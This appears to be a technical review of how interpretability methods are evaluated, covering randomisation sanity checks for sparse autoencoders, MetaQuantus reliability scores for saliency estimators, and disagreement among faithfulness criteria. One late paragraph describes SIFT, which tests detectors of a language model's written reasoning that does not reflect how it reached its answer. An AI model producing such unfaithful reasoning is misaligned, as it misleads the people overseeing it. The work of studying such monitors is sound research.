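The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients $z$ are the same, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues showed in small simulations that random networks with ReLUs can preserve this structure and may even strengthen it. The control lacks this structure because the vector for "trainers" is different every time.

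In the untrained models, the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader latents still had accurate descriptions. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found something the model learned, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

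*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, offers a partial reply. SAEs on a trained model clearly beat those on a random one on most measures, though only slightly on auto-interpretability. SAEs on the random model scored higher on one measure, which removes latents and checks whether only the intended concept is affected. According to the paper, however, the measures were designed to compare SAEs on the same model. A simple classifier that reads the model's activations without an SAE was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so part of any gap between SAEs can come from the models themselves.

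### Randomising the autoencoder instead

One way to avoid that problem is to keep the trained language model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they froze the dictionary directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they instead froze the weights that determine when each latent is active. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

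These partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a single latent that identifies a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

The closest matches mostly came from the version whose directions could move, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a new component of 0.6 at right angles to that starting direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. With fixed directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one, and its editing score was about 0.6.

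The result for identifying concepts is more convincing, because at one setting the SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

In another experiment, four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) were trained on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions, some used far more often than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of which were among the most frequently used. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

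Later work has adopted this control. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method for detecting fine-tuning in language models. The method worked about as well with a dictionary of random directions as with a trained SAE, so the paper does not present the result as evidence about SAE features. However, the paper tested only one random dictionary, and another might have done worse.

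### What a small gap says about the estimator

If an estimator gives similar scores to explanations of a trained and an untrained network, a high score isn't evidence that the explanation shows something the network learned. The explanations may still differ, as the latents in Heap and colleagues' experiments did, and if they do, the problem is what the estimator measures. Auto-interpretability measures whether a latent is easy to describe, and a latent that responds only to "trainers" is very easy to describe.

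The skill score roughly measures how large these gaps are. The table uses the random version as the reference and 1 as a perfect score. It includes results from *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts in single dimensions of a language model's activations, without an SAE.

| Measure | What is random | Random | Trained | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations (*SAEBench*) | Language model | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
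| Concepts in single dimensions, Mistral 7B | Language model | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.51 |
| Concepts in single dimensions, Qwen 3.5-4B | Language model | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.49 |
| Concepts in single dimensions, Gemma 3-4B | Language model | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.40 |
| Auto-interpretability (Korznikov and colleagues) | Part of the SAE | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Identifying a concept (Korznikov and colleagues) | Part of the SAE | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
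| Editing facts (Korznikov and colleagues) | Part of the SAE | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.04 |

The same raw gap can correspond to different levels of skill. Auto-interpretability and concept identification both improve by 0.03 over the random version, but the random version leaves much less room for improvement in auto-interpretability, so the skill there is more than twice as high. The auto-interpretability gap is also uncertain because it comes from a single run.

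The results for single dimensions show that an estimator can separate trained from untrained models. With a threshold of 0.75, *The Signs Were Always There* found none of its 175 concepts in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 in the random Mistral. It attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to token-embedding similarities that persist in the activations. It used only one random seed.

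A large gap between the scores for trained and untrained networks doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since the trained network may contain more information for any method to find. *SAEBench*'s classifier has a skill of 0.63 without using an SAE. To credit the SAE, a researcher would have to show that it adds something beyond what the activations already provide.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researcher randomises the network. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random weights on the same scale as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialisation did. A researcher who used only the model at initialisation as a baseline would have seen a larger gap and might have trusted the estimator more.

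Partly trained explanations provide further reference points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applied *SAEBench*'s measures to four SAEs at 28 stages of training each, and to a second group of 12 at 10 stages each. Scores on some of the measures got worse as training went on. Such a measure could still separate the first stage from the last, but it would rank the first stage higher.

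## How reliable the two tests are as estimators

An estimator is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable if it gives consistent scores under consistent conditions. Researchers cannot check validity without true attribution maps, but they can check reliability by changing the photograph or the network by a controlled amount and seeing whether the score responds sensibly.

MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues released in 2023, does this for ten estimators, including both randomisation tests. Nobody can verify how a map ought to respond to a change, so MetaQuantus tells small changes from destructive ones by checking whether the network's prediction has changed.

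### Small changes and destructive changes

MetaQuantus requires an estimator's scores to stay much the same after a small change that does not alter the predicted class, and to respond to a destructive change that does. Hedström and colleagues call these properties noise resilience and adversary reactivity.

The changes affect either the input or the weights. The table gives typical values, which the researcher adjusts to the data and the network.

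| What changes | Small change | Destructive change |
|---|---|---|
| Input: add a random number to every pixel | Between −0.001 and 0.001 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Weights: multiply every weight by a normal random number | Mean 1, spread 0.001 | Mean 1, spread 2 |

If the spread of 2 is a standard deviation, about 31% of the weights change sign.

The linear classifier with four features has gradient maps of (3, 1, −2, 0) for class A and (−1, 2, 0, 3) for class B, which give a random-logit score of −0.4. Multiplying each weight by a number very close to 1 changes neither ranking, so the score stays at −0.4. A destructive draw might multiply the weights for A by −1, 2, 1 and 3, and those for B by 2, −0.5, 1 and 1. The maps then become (−3, 2, −2, 0) and (−2, −1, 0, 3), and the score rises to 0.4. The random-logit test meets both demands with these draws.

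### From many scores to one number

MetaQuantus applies two criteria to each kind of change, which gives four components.

Intra-consistency is calculated separately for each explanation method. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each image's score before the change with its score afterwards, to check whether the scores have shifted up or down overall. A high p-value means no sign of a shift. For small changes, intra-consistency is the average p-value over several repeats, and for destructive changes it is 1 minus the average p-value.

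Inter-consistency compares scores image by image and method by method. After small changes, it is the share of cases in which a method keeps its rank among the others. After destructive changes, it is the share in which the score gets worse, which for both randomisation tests means that the similarity goes up.

The meta-consistency score is the plain average of the four components:

$$\text{MC} = \frac{\text{IAC}_{\text{small}} + \text{IAC}_{\text{destr}} + \text{IEC}_{\text{small}} + \text{IEC}_{\text{destr}}}{4}.$$

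IAC and IEC stand for intra-consistency and inter-consistency, and 1 is a perfect score.

An estimator can count as perfectly stable by its p-value even when every score changes greatly. Suppose four images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 before a small change, and 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 after it. The rises and falls balance, so the p-value is 1. If a small change only adds random ups and downs, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. An estimator with any such noise will average little more than 0.5 on this component, so the realistic maximum for the meta-consistency score is about 0.875.

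P-values also depend on the number of images. A shift that gives a p-value of 0.32 with 206 images would give about 0.03 with 1,024, even though the estimator would be no more reactive and no less stable.

### The scores of the two tests

Hedström and colleagues used four datasets, including customised MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. The scores average the results for changed inputs and changed weights.

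| Dataset | Network | Images | Explanation methods | Random-logit test | Parameter randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 206 | 3 | 0.604 | 0.697 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 1,024 | 6 | 0.666 | 0.583 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 1,024 | 6 | 0.689 | 0.570 |
| Customised MNIST | ResNet-9 | 384 | 6 | 0.713 | 0.657 |

The random-logit test did better than the parameter-randomisation test on the three datasets of small images, and on customised MNIST it had the highest score of all ten estimators. On ImageNet the parameter-randomisation test did better, scoring within 0.001 of the best estimator, Pixel-Flipping.

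### Two dummy estimators as a reference point

Hedström and colleagues built two useless estimators, or dummies, to check that MetaQuantus would detect them. One always returns the same scores, whatever the image, network or explanation method, and the other returns random scores unrelated to any of these. The dummies' results help to judge whether 0.6 or 0.7 is a good score. The table compares their components with those of the two real tests on ImageNet. The dummies' values in the bottom row are calculated from the published components.

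| Component | Random-logit | Parameter randomisation | Same scores every time | Unrelated random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change: no overall shift | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Small change: methods keep their rank | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Destructive change: overall shift | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Destructive change: scores get worse | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta-consistency score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

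A constant estimator, which ignores everything, can therefore score 0.5 because it is perfectly stable. On a scale where 0.5 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1, the random-logit test gets 0.21 on ImageNet, 0.33 on MNIST, 0.38 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.43 on customised MNIST. The parameter-randomisation test gets 0.39, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.31 on the same datasets, in the same order. Both tests beat the constant estimator on every dataset, but not by much.

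Real estimators can behave exactly like this dummy. The Pointing Game, a localisation estimator, checks whether the brightest pixel of a map falls inside a box around the object. When Hedström and colleagues changed the weights of the MNIST network, the Pointing Game's components were 1, 1, 0 and 0. They attribute this to the boxes, which are so large that the brightest pixel of even a poor map can easily fall inside them.

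The 0.31 is a less useful reference point than the 0.5. The random dummy draws its scores from a higher range after the change than before it, so its scores never get "worse" and its last component is always 0. Swapping the ranges would raise that component to 1 and the average to 0.56, close to the parameter randomisation test's 0.570 on Fashion-MNIST. A dummy that drew all its scores from one range would average about 0.46 with three explanation methods, since its p-values would average 0.5, half its scores would get worse, and a third of the ranks would match by chance.

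About nine-tenths of the gap between the two real tests on ImageNet comes from one component of the score, the response to destructive changes. After such a change, the random-logit score got worse in 51% of cases, about what chance would give. Stable rankings contribute much of the score for both tests.

### Does built-in randomness help?

The robustness and randomisation estimators had the highest scores overall. Hedström and colleagues suggest this may be because these estimators already contain some randomness. The robustness estimators, for example, use several noisy copies of the input.

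Randomness makes a score more stable only if the estimator combines many draws. The random-logit test uses one, so the claim that randomness stabilises its score is not convincing. If the class being explained were a breed of spaniel, and the test drew "teapot" before a small change and another breed of spaniel after it, the score could move a lot just because the drawn class was different.

For changed weights, the standard deviation of every random-logit component over the three repeats was 0.000 on all four datasets. Fresh random numbers would be unlikely to give the same results to three decimal places, so the repeats probably reused the old ones. If so, the reported uncertainty is too small.

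Other estimators in the same experiment also count against the suggestion. Faithfulness Correlation removes randomly chosen sets of pixels, and on ImageNet the explanation methods kept their rank in only about 34% of cases. With three methods, chance alone would give 33%. The entropy estimator contains no randomness, and under it the methods always kept their rank.

A simpler explanation for the stable rankings is that the methods' scores on the randomisation tests are far apart. One of the three methods used on ImageNet was the absolute gradient. Dropping the signs tends to make two maps more alike, so this method probably came last by too wide a margin for small changes to change its rank.

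### Changing the weights to judge a test that changes the weights

MetaQuantus' treatment of the parameter randomisation test seems somewhat circular. The test randomises a network's weights, and MetaQuantus grades the test partly by disturbing the same weights. An estimator designed to react to random weights might therefore have an unfair advantage.

If so, the parameter randomisation test should do better when MetaQuantus changes the weights than when it changes the inputs. It does worse on every dataset, and so does the random-logit test.

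| Dataset | Random-logit, inputs changed | Random-logit, weights changed | Parameter randomisation, inputs changed | Parameter randomisation, weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.644 | 0.564 | 0.762 | 0.631 |
| MNIST | 0.712 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.542 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.622 | 0.518 |
| Customised MNIST | 0.723 | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.641 |

The overlap may even put the parameter randomisation test at a disadvantage. Once MetaQuantus has disrupted the trained network, the test compares the maps of two bad networks. If an explanation method depends heavily on the weights, its similarity score will be close to 0 both before and after the disruption, so the score will barely change.

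I think the more serious circularity lies in the demand for reactivity itself.

MetaQuantus assumes that an explanation gets worse when the network or the input is heavily disrupted, much as the parameter randomisation test assumes that a map must change when the weights do. Either assumption can be false. In the linear classifier with four features, the gradient does not depend on the input, so the random-logit score stays at −0.4 however much noise MetaQuantus adds to the input. MetaQuantus would record this as a failure to react, although both the gradient and the score are correct.

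The same is true when the weights change, because the gradient is still exact for the altered linear model. A perfectly valid estimator of faithfulness would give the gradient the highest score both before and after the change, so its results would look much like those of the dummy estimator that always returns the same scores.

Hedström and colleagues partly concede this. In arguing for the last component, they assume that the score before the change is close to the best the method could get. They accept that this may not hold in practice and do not expect the component to reach 1.

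### The repaired tests

In 2024, Hedström, Weber and colleagues used MetaQuantus to compare the original parameter randomisation test with two variants. The smooth version averages maps over noisy copies of the input, and the efficient version measures the rise in a map's complexity. The comparison did not include the random-logit test.

They repeated the comparison with four sets of two to five explanation methods. The table averages the published scores over these sets.

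| Network and dataset | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.572 | 0.592 | 0.675 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.628 | 0.637 | 0.661 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.640 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.610 |

In the 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the efficient version came first nine times and the smooth version seven times. The original never came first, even though the researchers scored it only on the fully random network, a choice they expected to help it. But many of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which are often around 0.05. The efficient version's lead is large only on MNIST. The smooth version did slightly worse than the original on all four networks when the set consisted of the absolute gradient, LRP with the z⁺-rule and gradient times input.

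Greater reliability does not correct the faults that remain after the repairs. For example, fresh random maps still pass the smooth version very consistently.

The order of the two tests' 2023 scores may have reversed on ImageNet because of the explanation methods rather than the photographs. On ResNet-18, the original test scored anywhere from 0.576 to 0.691, depending on which explanation methods were in the set. That range of 0.115 is wider than the 0.093 gap between the two randomisation tests on ImageNet in 2023. Hedström and colleagues found that the choice of methods mattered little, but they checked this on the three datasets of small images and not on ImageNet, where they used three methods instead of six.

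### Agreement from one image to the next

MetaQuantus compares an image's scores before and after a change. It does not check whether an estimator ranks explanation methods in the same order on different images, which matters to someone choosing a method to use on new photographs.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with statistics from psychology. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

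$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give a value of 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues graded maps from four explanation methods and an edge detector, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a network with 86% accuracy. Their faithfulness estimators replace pixels and measure the effect on the network's output. The study did not cover the two randomisation tests.

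The highest alpha was 0.48, for an estimator that replaced the 100 most important pixels with the dataset's average colour. With random colours instead, alpha fell to 0.22. The 0.48 was partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low, and without it alpha was 0.37.

Estimators that should have measured the same thing often disagreed. Replacing the most important pixels first and replacing the least important first gave opposite rankings of the explanation methods, and the edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels were replaced first. For a given explanation method, the correlation between scores from replacing single pixels and scores from replacing the most important pixels in sequence was at most 0.34.

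A high score from MetaQuantus does not rule out this kind of inconsistency. An estimator could, for example, rank the gradient first and Grad-CAM last on every photograph of a dog, and the reverse on every photograph of a cat. Small changes to the photographs would not alter these rankings, so they would count as perfectly stable under MetaQuantus. But with equal numbers of dogs and cats, alpha would be about 0.

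Low agreement between images matters less for averages. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues could estimate each method's mean score very precisely, although scores varied widely between images.

Hedström and colleagues report that estimators from the same family, such as the two randomisation tests, have more similar MetaQuantus components than estimators from different families. They contrast this with the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because estimators with similar components are about equally reliable but can still rank explanation methods differently.

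### Meta-evaluation since 2024

Later studies have reused these ideas, mostly for other estimators. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the reliability tests from Tomsett and colleagues. In 2025, Eiras-Franco and colleagues ran MetaQuantus on one faithfulness estimator and two localisation estimators, both with and without their method of comparing each map to its inverse. Hedström and colleagues tested transformers in 2023, but only with localisation and complexity estimators, so their scores for the randomisation tests all come from convolutional networks.

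*SIFT* (2026) applies the same two requirements to methods for detecting when a language model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. A detector's verdict should stay the same after edits that leave the faithfulness of the reasoning unchanged, and should move in the right direction after edits that alter it. Independent checks confirm that the second kind of edit does alter faithfulness. The correct response to each edit is therefore known, which is not the case in MetaQuantus.

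*SIFT* also combines the two results with a harmonic mean, scaled by the share of cases that the detector covers, instead of a plain average. The harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which is 0 if either of them is 0. Applied to MetaQuantus, with $a$ as the average of the two stability components and $b$ as the average of the two reactivity components, it would reduce the constant dummy's score from 0.5 to 0. The scores of the real tests on ImageNet would barely move, at 0.59 for the random-logit test and 0.70 for the parameter randomisation test. That would make a score of 0.6 much easier to interpret.

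Reliability still can't settle which estimator to use. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that an estimator can reliably measure the wrong requirement. They construct a model with four features and an output of 20, and compare three attribution maps using three faithfulness criteria. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of removing each feature. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the two highest-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those two are removed.

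| Attribution map | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each criterion. The nine numbers contain no noise, so repeating the measurements would give the same disagreement. The first map perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it comes last on the other two criteria because the features interact when two are removed together.

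Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion must depend on what the explanation claims about the model and how people will use it. A bank that must give a rejected applicant the main reasons for its decision may need a different criterion from a developer looking for a bug. Their framework covers criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so neither randomisation test fits.
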